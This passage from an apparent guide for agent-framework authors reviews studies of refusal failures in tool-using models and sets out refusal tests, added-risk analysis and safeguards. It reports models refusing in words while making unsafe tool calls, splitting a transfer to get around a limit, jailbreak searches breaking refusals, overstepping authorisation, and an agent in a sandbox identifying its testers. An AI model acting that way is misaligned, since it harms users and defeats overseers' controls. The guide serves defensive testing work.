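*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model. A user who claimed to be a company's general counsel asked for a restricted legal file. The model refused, offered to demonstrate how it would use the search tool, and said it would not run the search. But the same reply contained a working tool call that requested privileged files.

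### Conditioned divergence

Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had three matched versions: one for chat without tools, one for ordinary tool use, and one for tool use with added pressure or jailbreak-style wording. Half of the requests, 384, were harmful.

They invented five tools for each field, including ones to retrieve a patient's record, change a grade or start a wire transfer. Each tool had one forbidden action, making 20 in all, and a short program checked every call against them. For example, a call to the patient-record tool was unsafe if it asked for protected health information. The checks also flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of the harmless runs, depending on the model.

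Their main measure is conditioned divergence, the share of requests refused in chat whose tool version leads to an unsafe call. Requests that the model didn't refuse in chat don't count, so a model can't get a high score just by refusing very little.

Qwen3-14B had the highest score, 51.9%. It refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat, but made an unsafe call in 150 of those 289 cases when it got the ordinary tool versions. The counts in the table were calculated from the published rates.

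| Model | Refused in chat, out of 384 | Of those, unsafe with tools | Conditioned divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 289 | 150 | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 167 | 48 | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 292 | 67 | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 243 | 32 | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 256 | 25 | 9.8% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high, so chat refusal rates are a poor predictor of behaviour with tools. The models didn't need much pressure to diverge. The pressured versions raised divergence to 65.7% for Qwen and 34.7% for Mistral, but didn't raise it for the other three models.

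Much of the apparent safety in Command R's 9.8% comes from the model's generally low tool use. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Framework developers try hard to increase tool use, and when Gupta and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged it, Command R's divergence rose from 8% to 18%.

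Some of the divergence may come from the wording, because the chat versions never mention tools, while the tool versions often name one. The team also recorded the calls without carrying them out, so the results measure what the models tried to do, not how much harm they would have caused. In one case, a user asked Gemma to "quietly pull" a patient's record but gave no patient number, and the model made one up. A real hospital system might have returned nothing.

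### Separating the tools from the wording

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) dealt with the wording problem by leaving the harmful request unchanged and varying only the instructions and tools around it. They took the requests from AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks for agents, and tested eight open-weight models, mostly with extended reasoning switched off.

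Refusal rates fell in all eight models between plain chat and full tool use. The smallest drop was 15.5 percentage points, for Gemma 4 12B. The largest was for Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 94.1% of the requests in chat and 9.6% with tools. The team counted a tool run as compliance only if the model called the function that the task needed, so some failed attempts to comply may have been counted as refusals, and the real drops may be larger.

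Telling a model without tools that it was an autonomous agent had little effect on refusals. Showing it the tools reduced them much more, even when the instructions still asked for an answer in ordinary prose. This step accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop in refusals, depending on the model. Adding a tool to a framework may therefore weaken refusals even in runs where the model never needs that tool.

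The models still seemed to recognize harmful requests when they had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues could distinguish harmful from harmless requests in the models' internal activity nearly as well with tools as without. But with tools, a request had to register as more harmful before the model refused it. Gupta and colleagues found a related change. In four of their five models, the internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were present. Restoring the signal prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, but mostly because the models stopped calling tools at all, so the weaker signal is at best part of the reason the models made unsafe calls.

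Refusals with tools were also easier to break. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model had refused both in chat and with tools, then searched automatically for small changes to the prompt that would make it comply. Within 40 steps, the search broke all of Llama 3.1 70B's refusals with tools and none of its refusals in chat.

This is a problem for the example framework, whose local option is Llama 3.1. A user with an ordinary laptop would probably choose the 8B version, which refused fewer than a tenth of the harmful tasks once it had tools. Its refusals are therefore not much of a safeguard in the framework, however well it refuses in chat.

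### Frontier models and other kinds of tool

The gap also appears in leading models, not just small open-weight ones. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models in February 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They accessed the models through hosted services, so any filters there could still act. The tests used invented tools in six regulated fields and included both plain requests and several jailbreak techniques.

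They looked for runs that contained both a refusal and a forbidden call. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal, but it had made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). Claude's rate was 7.2% under the same prompt and 1.0% when a safety reminder replaced the encouragement. These percentages aren't comparable with Gupta and colleagues' conditioned divergence, because a model that refuses in chat but complies without comment when it has tools would raise conditioned divergence without changing the rates reported here.

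The 211 runs may include some less alarming cases, in which the model fetched the data, realised what it was and refused to pass it on. The user would then get nothing, although in a real system the query would already have run. The scoring was also strict, because in four of the six fields any call to a tool that accessed sensitive data counted as forbidden.

With a neutral prompt, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of the runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of this lead to Claude's avoidance of tools, since it called none in 74% of the runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models did about equally badly. This explanation seems to give Claude slightly too little credit, because a model that refuses a harmful request should call no tools. Testing the model on harmless requests too would show whether it avoids tools out of caution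 or avoids them in general.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) included such a check in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They gave seven small open-weight models a tool that fetches web pages and 296 harmful requests, each linking to a relevant page. The models fetched the page for between 7.8% and 89.9% of these requests. When asked only to summarise the same page, they fetched it at least 95% of the time. Three closed models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, fetched it for 21% to 44% of the harmful requests. Fetching a page is much less serious than moving money, but after doing so the open-weight models gave a harmful answer 74.5% of the time on average.

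The open-weight models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the tool calls they made for harmful requests. Mistral 7B had the lowest fetching rate, 7.8%, but 67.2% of its responses were harmful because it usually answered from memory. A test that counts only tool calls would have ranked it the safest of the seven models.

Models with tools may also break rules when the request isn't malicious. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) simulated a bank with a $1,000 limit on each transfer and a ban on splitting payments to get around it. Llama 3.1 70B never advised breaking the rules in chat, but with tools it broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. In one example, a model refused a $2,000 transfer in chat, then used the tool to make two transfers of $1,000.

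Mistral 7B was less consistent. It followed the rules on plain requests even with tools, but broke them 76% of the time when the prompt described the transfer as an internal adjustment. When the prompt described an emergency, it broke them 18% of the time, both in chat and with tools. So access to tools doesn't make every model worse at every task, and authors can't estimate their own framework's violation rate by using one from a paper.

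### Safety reminders and refusal tools

The easiest remedy is to add a reminder to the framework's standing instructions, for instance to check that an action is authorised before calling a tool. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, a reminder cut Gemma's conditioned divergence from 0.25 to 0.03 and Llama's from 0.37 to 0.11. Qwen's fell only from 0.63 to 0.39, so it still made unsafe calls on more than a third of the requests it refused in chat.

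Cartagena and Teixeira got similar results with their reminder. The share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude. But in 219 runs across the six models, the model still both refused and made a forbidden call. Nawal and colleagues combined a warning with a tool description that discouraged unsafe use, and the models still fetched pages for 6% to 72% of the harmful requests.

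Authors should also look for instructions that have the opposite effect. It is natural to tell an agent to use its tools proactively, since otherwise it may describe a task instead of doing it. When Cartagena and Teixeira added an instruction like this, GPT-5.2's share of runs without a forbidden call fell from 31% to 16%. (DeepSeek V3.2 went the other way, because for some reason it called fewer tools when encouraged to call more.)

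A more elaborate remedy is to make refusal a tool the model can call. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a framework in which the model first makes a plan and can then write a short safety check. It then calls either an ordinary tool or a refusal tool, which ends the run. On AgentHarm's harmful tasks, adding these steps raised the refusal rate from 0% to 92% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 91% for GPT-5, with no extra training.

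With the added steps, GPT-4o also refused 19% of the benign tasks in AgentHarm and GPT-5 refused 24%, though neither had refused any before. These tasks closely resemble the harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. On the ordinary tasks in another benchmark, GPT-4o completed 93% and GPT-5 completed 99%, slightly more than without the added steps.

The rise from 0% makes the benefit look larger than it was, because the original set-up had no refusal tool. Agarwal and colleagues also report a harm score, the average harm across all the harmful tasks. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.31 to 0.07, a big improvement. GPT-5's fell only from 0.11 to 0.06, and refusing almost a quarter of the benign tasks is a serious drawback for that reduction. The average harm rose sharply among the harmful tasks that each model still accepted, probably because these were the ones it failed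 to recognise as harmful.

Training can make a model refuse more often or less often. Before Agarwal and colleagues trained Phi-4, an open-weight model, it refused 43% of the benign tasks and 94% of the harmful ones. Afterwards it refused 19% of the benign tasks and 88% of the harmful ones. Training Qwen2.5-7B raised its refusals of harmful tasks from 74% to 87%, and of benign tasks only from 13% to 15%. When the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with the refusal tool but without the written safety check, it refused only 59% of the harmful tasks. The check therefore seems to contribute substantially to refusals of harmful tasks, though the 59% comes from a single training run.

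Nawal and colleagues found that training a model to refuse in plain text can also make it call tools less often for harmful requests, although some unsafe calls remained. Researchers who use a hosted model usually can't retrain it, so their practical options are prompts, a refusal tool and rules that block forbidden calls. Cartagena and Teixeira found that such rules significantly reduced leaks of personal data, but they found no sign that the models attempted fewer forbidden calls. If the rules miss a case, the model is likely to make the forbidden call, so a test should record attempted calls as well as completed ones.

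### Tests of newer models

These experiments are better evidence about older models and simple frameworks than about the best systems of late 2026. Most of the models were small, and the frontier models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested now have successors. Gupta and colleagues' framework had no planning or memory, and the invented tools had no logins or permission checks. A real system might stop some of the calls that the experiments counted as unsafe. But it would also let a model spread a harmful task over many harmless-looking steps, which checks on single calls would miss. The rates could therefore be too high or too low for a particular framework.

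Providers now test their models for misuse as agents before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handles harmful agentic requests, such as those to commit fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in cybersecurity tests with Claude Code, its coding framework. Sonnet 5 also refused legitimate requests more often, as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did when given a refusal tool.

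Newer models aren't safer in every respect. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 included malicious use of coding and computer-use agents. In the general safety tests, the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Adding the safety instructions from the prompt on Anthropic's chat site improved the model's behaviour. A framework that calls a Claude model through the API supplies its own prompt, so its developers have to write equivalent instructions themselves.

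Behaviour can also change a great deal from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The test measures overstepping rather than refusal, but a framework's results with the older model would clearly be a poor guide to its behaviour with the newer one.

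The providers' results suggest that the gap in refusal rates between chat and tool use has probably narrowed in the best hosted models. Those results don't cover a research system's own prompts and tools, or a local model that a user substitutes, so authors have to measure refusal rates in both cases.

### A test for the example framework

The example framework's authors can run a useful test in a few days.

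1. **List the forbidden actions before running anything.** The list might include sending saved passwords to an address the user didn't choose, deleting files outside the working folder, and storing a skill that does either.
2. **Write matched requests.** Sixty harmful requests and sixty similar but harmless ones are a reasonable start. Each request should have the same wording in chat and in the framework.
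3. **Run both versions on every supported model.** The framework should have the prompt, tools and settings that users will get. For the example framework, this means testing the hosted model and Llama 3.1 separately.
4. **Score every run by the same rules.** The authors should record whether the model refused in writing, attempted a forbidden action, completed one, or gave harmful help in text.
5. **Repeat the test after any relevant change.** A new model version, tool or standing instruction is enough to justify a rerun.

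The wording in the second step needs care. Nawal and colleagues changed one part of a request at a time and found that the requested operation, such as explaining how to produce something, had the largest effect on whether models called the tool. Making the operation neutral changed the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic. If the chat version asks the model to "steal" passwords and the framework version asks it to "collect" them, the comparison will partly measure the effect of changing the verb.

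Scoring is harder for the example framework than for Gupta and colleagues' tools because its main tool runs whatever program the model writes, and the tool's name reveals almost nothing about what that program will do. The authors should run the programs in a sandbox with fake passwords and files, and record what each program reads, deletes or tries to send. They also need to start each run without the skills stored in earlier runs, or an early unsafe program could affect later results.

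Harmless requests help correct the scoring rules as well as measure excessive refusals. For example, a user might ask the framework to move their own passwords into a password manager. A rule against reading any saved password would wrongly flag this task, so the rule should concern where the passwords go. After fixing the rule, the authors should rescore every run with it, including runs that already had the result they wanted.

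Written refusals are harder to score with fixed rules. Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to classify them, and a second Claude model classified 97.4% of a sample the same way. The example framework's team could do the same and read a sample themselves. If they plan to include jailbreaks, they should first get the provider's permission.

Suppose the hosted model refuses 54 of the 60 harmful requests in chat, and the framework makes an unsafe call on 3 of those 54. Its conditioned divergence is 5.6%. The paper should also give the results for the other 6 requests. If the framework acts unsafely on all 6, its overall rate is 9 of 60, or 15%, which matters more to a potential victim. Beside these figures, the paper should give the number of harmless requests the framework completed, because a framework that does nothing would otherwise get a perfect score.

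A perfect score on 60 requests is also consistent with a true rate of unsafe calls as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no unsafe calls in 60 independent trials would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The two-sided exact interval, the kind that Cartagena and Teixeira report, extends to about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates the one-sided limit, so it takes about 300 trials with no unsafe calls to lower that limit to 1%.

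The trials have to be reasonably independent for this to work. Running 20 requests three times each gives 60 runs, but the model may well respond to a given request the same way every time. If it always does, there are really only 20 trials, and a result with no failures is still consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 14%. New requests are therefore more useful than repeats, though a few repeats help show how much the model's answers vary.

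Cost is rarely a good reason to skip the test. Cartagena and Teixeira spent about $120 on API fees for roughly 17,500 short runs, or less than a cent each. The example framework's test needs 480 runs for two models, which would cost about $3 at that price. Runs in which a model writes and tests programs take many more requests, but even at a hundred times the price per run, the test would cost about $330. The authors' own time would cost more, mostly for writing the requests and rules, but they can reuse both when the model changes.

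## Measure what the framework adds to the bare model

Refusal tests measure which requests a model will carry out. Authors also need to know what people can do with the framework that they couldn't do with the model alone. Many don't measure this because they reason that anyone can already use the model, so a framework for it adds no risk.

### The no-added-risk argument

The argument has three premises.

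1. Anyone who might misuse the framework can already use the model.
2. The framework doesn't help them do anything harmful that they couldn't do about as easily with the model alone.
3. A release that adds no risk needs no safeguards.

Authors can check the premise about access by looking up who can use the model. The premise is usually true, but it fails for skills written by a model that only vetted organizations can use, because those skills run without the model. Whether a risk-free release needs safeguards is a judgement about responsibility, but what the framework adds is an empirical question that can't be settled by a licence or usage policy.

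Similarly, some AI companies argue that they can relax their safeguards once a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions that would have to hold for the risk of misuse to stay the same. Bad actors must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely.

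All three conditions can fail for a framework too. Someone may not realise a model can do a task until they see it in a framework's list of examples, and may lack the skill to write the surrounding code. The example framework also combines a hosted model, which writes good programs but refuses many harmful requests, with a local model that refuses fewer but writes worse programs. A released skill gives the local model's users a program they might not have got from either model.

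### Six steps for assessing added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from computer security to judge what open-weight models add to existing risks. The method also works for frameworks if "without open-weight models" becomes "without this framework". The table applies it to the example framework's password-gathering skill.

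| Step | The password-gathering skill |
|---|---|
| Name the threat | Someone with little technical skill gets a few minutes at another person's unlocked computer and copies the saved passwords |
| Describe the existing risk | Password-stealing programs already circulate, and many browsers can export saved passwords |
| Describe the existing defences | Browsers may ask for the computer's password first; antivirus programs block known stealers; two-step login limits the damage |
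| Look for evidence of added risk | Run the skill on a test machine with those defences on, and compare it with the browser's own export function |
| Judge how easy new defences would be | Before release, the authors can make the skill ask for the computer's password, or drop it; afterwards they can't change existing copies |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Results may differ between browsers, and nobody knows how many thieves would find the skill |

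The verdict depends mostly on whether the skill can get past the browser's password prompt, which can be measured. If the prompt stops it, a thief gains almost nothing over the export function. If it gets past, the authors have released a more harmful tool than a casual thief had before.

Each threat needs its own analysis. The conclusion about this skill doesn't apply to the framework's ability to write new programs, for instance. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers often lump different cybersecurity threats together. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete, though not necessarily wrong.

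They also assessed two threats themselves. They judged that open-weight models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They found that the models added considerably to the risk of people making sexual images of real people without consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but adapted models made it much easier for non-experts.

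As of February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in using open-weight models against software flaws. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro are now good at exploiting real flaws, so that conclusion needs rechecking before it is reused.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for threats nobody has thought of. It therefore isn't enough on its own for deciding whether to release something.

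### A sixfold gap on 50 tasks

For a framework, the method calls for evidence about ability. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of 50 mobile coding tasks in OpenCode, an open-source framework, and 12% in Cursor, a commercial code editor.

OpenCode solved one task and Cursor solved six, which is at best weak evidence that Cursor is the better framework. Fisher's exact test, which treats the two results as separate samples, gives a p-value of about 0.11, meaning that two equally good frameworks would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time. A paired test is more suitable because both frameworks attempted the same tasks. Its p-value is about 0.06 if Cursor also solved OpenCode's one task and about 0.13 if it didn't.

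The original study, *SWE-Bench Mobile* by Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), gives further reasons for caution. With another model, GPT-5.1, the order reversed, and OpenCode solved 6% of tasks to Cursor's 2%. The tests also checked only the text of each proposed change, without compiling or running the app. Costs differed too, but Cursor cost less, at $3.50 a task compared with $9.33 for OpenCode, which makes its lead more impressive.

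### Better evidence on framework gains

Gertler and colleagues also cite a more controlled result, in which one package of framework changes raised the number of software tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. The model had little room for earlier text in these tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports a larger gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 real software problems. The model solved about 33% in a simple framework and 62.2% in the best public one. The best frameworks typically gave models more computing time or more tools, and often included prompts designed for the test.

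Newer comparisons suggest that the choice of framework matters less for strong models. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven frameworks on 274 office and software tasks. For nine of the models, the best and worst frameworks were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart on a 100-point scale. The tenth, a small model called Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in one framework and 25.9 in another. Models with higher average scores generally varied less between frameworks.

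Each of those combinations ran only once, so some of the gaps may be luck. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this variation by rerunning the same model in the same framework. On 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the same share as switching to another framework.

One of the three frameworks tested, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. On a larger set of about 445 problems, it came within 0.2 points of Claude Code, a full commercial product, on average across four models. Differences were larger in some cases. OpenCode, the third framework, trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, but on the hard problems it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

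These results give the no-added-risk argument some support. If a general coding framework runs a strong model, it may well add little to what the model can do with a command line. (A chat model without any tools can't edit a file at all, but anyone can download a minimal framework, so a fair "bare model" should have a command line.)

### Skills and dual-use fields

Stored skills have larger effects, both good and bad. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested three leading combinations of model and framework with and without skills. Skills prepared by people raised the share of tasks solved by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points. When the models wrote their own skills before starting, they did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than with no skills. Sometimes the model never found the skills it had written, and sometimes the skills contained errors stated as fact.

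The example framework keeps only skills that passed a test, so it should avoid some of those failures. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that improves its skills automatically. Scores on the same benchmark were 60.7% with that system's skills, 56.4% with human-prepared skills and 45.5% with no skills. The benchmark's tasks include cybersecurity, natural science and office work.

Skills and other framework code can also transfer ability from a strong model to a weak one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models built frameworks for weaker ones to use on puzzles about what people believe and intend. The weaker models' gains were roughly ten times the usual variation between runs. If this also holds for programs, the example framework's 400 skills would help users of Llama 3.1, the model with the fewest safeguards around it, more than users of Claude.

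A tool can add a lot of risk in one openly dual-use field and almost none in another. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes attempts to get the most dangerous performance out of OpenAI's gpt-oss. On biology tests, most of the improvement came from a web-browsing tool and from training the model not to refuse. Neither helped meaningfully on cybersecurity tests, where having the model choose the best of several possible next steps helped only slightly.

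### The paired test

Authors can measure their framework's effect by giving the same model the same tasks with and without the framework. Suppose the example framework's developers choose 100 computing tasks that none of the stored skills performs, and get these results.

| | Solved without the framework | Not solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved with the framework** | 17 | 15 |
| **Not solved with it** | 3 | 65 |

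Of 100 tasks, the framework solves 32 and the bare model solves 20. Their results differ on 18 tasks, of which the framework alone solves 15 and the bare model alone solves 3. McNemar's exact test uses only these 18. If the framework made no difference, each would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.008, which is the p-value. Fisher's test on the totals would give about 0.08 because it doesn't account for both systems attempting the same tasks.

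Two frameworks can disagree on many cases without either being clearly better. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares two frameworks for Qwen on 570 cases and finds that they disagreed on 134. One framework did better on 75 of those and the other on 59, a difference that is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.2).

The developers should also run both the framework and the bare model at least twice. Liu and Han found that the three frameworks, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored within 0.2 points of each other on the first run of the larger set. On the second run, one trailed another by a statistically significant 3.4 points. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant, so a team that published only the second run would have reported an effect that may not exist.

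Giving the framework and the bare model the same computing budget matters just as much. If a framework uses five times as much computing on each task, part of its advantage may come from the extra attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) compares ways of improving an agent under a fixed computing budget. The developers could similarly give the bare model five tries at each task, since a user can easily see whether a program works.

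Suppose the bare model then solves 29 tasks, 25 of which the framework also solves. Only the framework solves another 7, and only the bare model solves the other 4, which gives a p-value of about 0.55. Most of the apparent gain came from spending more. The money the developers spent writing the skills should not count against the framework here, because a person who downloads the skills doesn't have to pay it.

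Answers can also leak into the test. In Liu and Han's early runs with internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published solution in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and disabled internet access.

Finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists when there are few tasks. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while a test with 445 tasks would detect one of 5 points four times out of five. With 100 tasks, the example framework's developers would usually miss a real gain of 5 points.

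### Choosing what to compare with

The same framework can look dangerous or harmless depending on the baseline. Besides the bare model, developers could test people who use ordinary tools without a language model, and the best public framework running the same hosted model.

| Baseline | Tasks solved, out of 100 | Gain with the example framework (32 solved) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 8 | 24 | A large increase, about half of it from the model |
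| Bare model with a command line | 20 | 12 | The framework adds ability |
| Best public framework | 31 | 1 | No sign of any addition |

Authors usually claim that their framework adds nothing to the model, and the right baseline for testing that claim is the bare model. The best public framework is the right baseline for deciding whether keeping this release private would protect anyone, provided that potential attackers know about that framework and can easily use it. Comparing the new framework with working without a language model shows how much more people can do now than before these models existed, which is what matters to potential victims.

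*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* criticises AI developers for being inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use. Framework authors can avoid this by naming the baseline, its version and the date. They should report how their framework compares with at least the bare model and the best public framework, because either comparison alone could mislead.

A provider's own tests can't replace this comparison, because adding a framework often materially changes a model's tool use or agent abilities. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) advises developers of open-weight models to test again after any such change instead of relying on earlier assessments.

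### Objections to relying on added risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many small additions can add up to a large one. If each new framework made an attack 5% more likely to succeed than the last, twenty of them would make it about 2.7 times as likely. Frameworks may not accumulate gains in this way. A study cited by Liu and Han found no significant improvement across 35 consecutive releases of one framework with a fixed model, although token use nearly doubled. Testing against the same baseline each year would show whether gains accumulate.

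Most authors will prefer a recent baseline, though, and each release raises the baseline for the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes judging new open-weight models only against earlier ones, which nobody can withdraw, as a "slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that organisations have no shared baseline, so total risk could grow without anyone noticing.

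The forum post *marginal risk is bs* goes further and objects to institutions using marginal risk at all, because it can excuse unacceptable risks. To see why someone might think so, suppose three frameworks each have an independent 80% chance of enabling some attack. The chance that at least one does is 99.2%, and it would still be 96% if any one team withdrew its framework, so each team can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after exposure at several asbestos mines. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would hold them all liable.

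This is a good objection to the idea that a release with no added risk needs no safeguards. It is a weaker reason to withhold a framework, because keeping it private protects almost nobody if three equivalents are already freely available. A low added risk can therefore be a reason to publish a framework without being a reason to skip an easy safeguard, such as removing the password-gathering skill.

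Another problem is that the share of tasks solved measures peak ability, while many criminals care more about cost and convenience. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han found no detectable difference in success between Claude Code and OpenCode, but a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in one and 1.36 yuan in the other. That difference would matter to a fraudster who needs thousands of successes. A released framework can also make up for a lack of skill. Tse and colleagues list agent engineering among the abilities of professional teams, not ordinary users, and a released framework gives ordinary users the results of that work. The non-consensual images that Kapoor and colleagues studied show how harmful it can be to make an existing ability easier to use.

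Authors can record the cost and human time required per solved task. They could also ask a few beginners to do harmless tasks with and without the framework, a small version of what the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls an uplift study.

However, results on harmless tasks may not reliably predict results on harmful ones. A framework that helps with spreadsheets might not help with an attack, just as browsing helped gpt-oss in biology but not in cybersecurity. The results could also err in the other direction if the model refuses the harmful version. Even within ordinary coding, OpenCode's lead with DeepSeek was 14 points on the hard problems but less than 2 points on the larger set.

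The best test tasks are harmless but require the same operations as the threat the authors named at the start. Authors can test the password-gathering skill by having it move fake passwords between test accounts, and a security framework by giving it hacking exercises on machines built for practice. Authors whose framework could help with biological weapons should ask the provider or a specialist institute to run the tests instead of inventing their own.

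Even well-chosen tests can underestimate a framework, because someone may later find a better way to use it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this point about models and acknowledges that there is no clear limit to how hard testers should try. Authors should report how much time and money they spent looking for better prompts and settings, because finding no gain after a month is much stronger evidence than finding none after an afternoon.

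## Add the missing safeguards and write the statement

Authors who list, trace and test everything in a release usually find a few gaps. In the example framework, one setting switches off the provider's filters, the model carries out some requests that it refuses in chat, one skill gathers passwords, and nobody has read most of the logs. Each gap is fairly easy to fix, but some fixes protect only the people who choose to keep them.

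### Measures that users can remove

Anyone who downloads the framework's code can remove its safeguards, including approval prompts before file deletion, sandboxes, blocked network connections and rules against certain tool calls. For people who leave them in place, these measures limit the damage from the model's mistakes and from hostile instructions that the model reads in a web page or a file. They do very little to stop a user who wants to cause harm.

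Users can't remove a protection that is outside the download. Authors can leave a dangerous skill out, keep logs on a server that only approved researchers can reach, or limit what visitors can do in a demonstration the authors host. The provider's filters are also outside the download, but they work only while the user calls the provider's model.

The right measure therefore depends on the threat. An approval prompt works well against accidental deletion but poorly against password theft. The costs in this table are rough estimates for the example framework.

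| Measure | Gap it addresses | Cost | What it can't do | Can a user remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated execution with no network | Model-written programs run with the user's privileges | Two or three days' work; some tasks fail | Stop someone from running a skill elsewhere | Yes |
| Human approval of irreversible actions | Refusals fail once the model has tools | A day's work; interruptions for users | Help a user who approves without reading | Yes |
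| Safe default settings | One setting removes the provider's filters | An hour or two | Bind anyone who changes the settings | Yes |
| Named model version | Users run a different model from the one in the tests | A new test when the provider retires the model | Stop the provider from changing its filters | Yes |
| Withheld skills | Some skills are dangerous without any model | Two days' reading; harder replication | Stop someone from writing the same program | No |
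| Logs on request | Logs may contain private details | Someone has to answer requests | Recall a copy that an approved person leaks | No |
| Use terms | Users don't know what the authors intended | An hour | Stop people who ignore them | No, but they can ignore them |
| Contact and withdrawal plan | People find problems after the release | A few hours a year | Delete copies that people already have | No |

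### Setting the measures up

The example framework has to contact the provider, but the programs the model writes rarely need the internet. The authors can run just those programs in a container with no network connection and a copy of the user's folder, so a bad program can't damage the original. If a task needs a website, the user can allow that one address.

A sandbox may still reveal more than its builders expect. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described running an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred an operator's identity and reconstructed part of AISI's research history. AISI has also built a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers. Authors whose framework runs attack code should probably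 run it on a separate machine.

Approval works best when the framework rarely requests it. If it prompts users to approve all 40 commands in a run, most will soon approve them without reading. It should request approval only for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a message or making a payment. The authors can reduce the number of these actions by making some reversible, for instance by moving files to a trash folder instead of deleting them. In an unattended run, nobody can give approval, so the framework should skip and record any action that needs it.

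Naming an exact model version lets users run what the authors tested. When the provider retires that version, the authors have to test its replacement and shouldn't assume it is safer. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in OpenAI's own test of whether a model exceeds its authorisation. But in September 2026, AISI found that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

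For authors who don't want to publish everything, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests publishing a redacted version with the reasons for the redactions, sharing the artifact with vetted researchers who want to replicate the work, or announcing the artifact now and releasing it once the risk has fallen. The example framework's authors could publish the 40 skills that their results depend on and share most of the others on request.

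Withholding part of a system protects less when outsiders can easily recreate what was withheld. A competent programmer could rewrite the password-gathering skill, so leaving it out mainly hinders people who can't program, and coding agents may help them recreate it too. In October 2026 AISI published tests of whether such agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information, because the answer affects how well access controls work.

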